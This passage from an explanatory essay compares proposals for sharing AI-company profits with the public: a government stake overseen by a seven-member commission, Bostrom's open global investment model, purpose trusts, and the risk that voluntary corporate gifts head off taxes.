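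Critics worry about power as well as money. Under the Sanders plan, a seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public. Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* presents this as a great deal of influence for seven people. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict between regulating a company and owning part of it. If blocking a dangerous model halved Anthropic's value, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $37 billion, and one with a 50% stake would lose about $375 billion. Governments already have an interest in company profits because they tax them, so a 5% stake would make the conflict only somewhat worse, but a 50% stake would make it severe.

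Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds like Norway's and Alaska's, because oil stays in the ground until someone extracts it, while an AI company's best engineers can leave. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. Some members of the public may gain without any new law. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some large public pension plans stand to profit from Anthropic's shares.

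### Open global investment

Bostrom, whose 2014 book introduced the windfall clause, now favours a model in which people and governments anywhere can buy shares in the companies that build advanced AI. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to seize them or impose special punitive taxes. Foreign governments, including rivals, would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom thinks that powerful people who own shares would want to protect everyone's property rights, and that rival countries would have less reason to race.

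Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American government takeover. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If every American had an equal stake in a nationalised AI project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and someone with no savings gets nothing from either. Bostrom suggests, though, that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

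The bigger weakness is that new investors must pay the market price for their shares. If the market already expects Anthropic to earn trillions, the price reflects those earnings, and the gain goes to whoever owned the shares before. New investors get a windfall only if AI turns out to be more profitable than the market expected. Open investment can spread that chance around the world, but it does much less to spread the gains that founders and early investors have already made. Open investment is compatible with ordinary taxes on those gains, but the promise not to impose punitive taxes could rule out a levy aimed at AI profits.

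### Purpose trusts as social ownership

An article in Jacobin argued in August 2026 for taking AI companies away from wealthy investors without giving them to the state. It argued that a large public stake would probably not serve the public well while the very rich have so much political power. It proposed purpose trusts, which would let "different priorities, visions, and approaches" coexist. One trust might develop AI for medicine and another for education, and no single election could change the purposes of both.

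This answers the objection about seven commissioners, but the trusts would still have to get the shares. Half of Anthropic alone would cost about $750 billion at the listing valuation, so either the owners would have to give up their shares or a government would have to take them. *Shared Code* also warns that a trust can usually raise money only if the company has positive cash flow, which frontier developers generally lack. Trusts that each have their own purpose could also easily leave out people no founder thought of, and governments would still need taxes to support those people.

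### Whether voluntary giving forestalls taxes

All the voluntary schemes face the suspicion that companies are giving some money away to keep governments from taking more. Salvaggio (2026) called OpenAI's April proposals a "policymercial" in the title of a critique, and Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation. A company's gifts can have this effect even if its motives are good, because politicians may feel less urgency to act once it has promised billions.

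The best reply is that a gift takes no power away from a government. O'Keefe and colleagues stressed that a private contract cannot override a tax, and they wanted the public to keep pressing companies that had signed. A legislature can accept the money this year and pass a tax the next, and if it passes no tax, the recipients still have the gift.

A company's voluntary gift can leave the public worse off if it makes a tax less likely. Whether it does depends partly on the size of the gift. Suppose a tax would raise $100 billion a year. A gift of $10 billion a year leaves the public better off on average unless it lowers the chance of the tax by more than ten percentage points. A gift of $1 billion a year does harm if it lowers the chance by more than one point, which is easy to imagine if the company advertises it well. Small, heavily publicized gifts therefore deserve the most suspicion.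 A company that wants to avoid that suspicion can make its gift irrevocable, attach no conditions about future taxes, and publicly support a tax that would also apply to its competitors.
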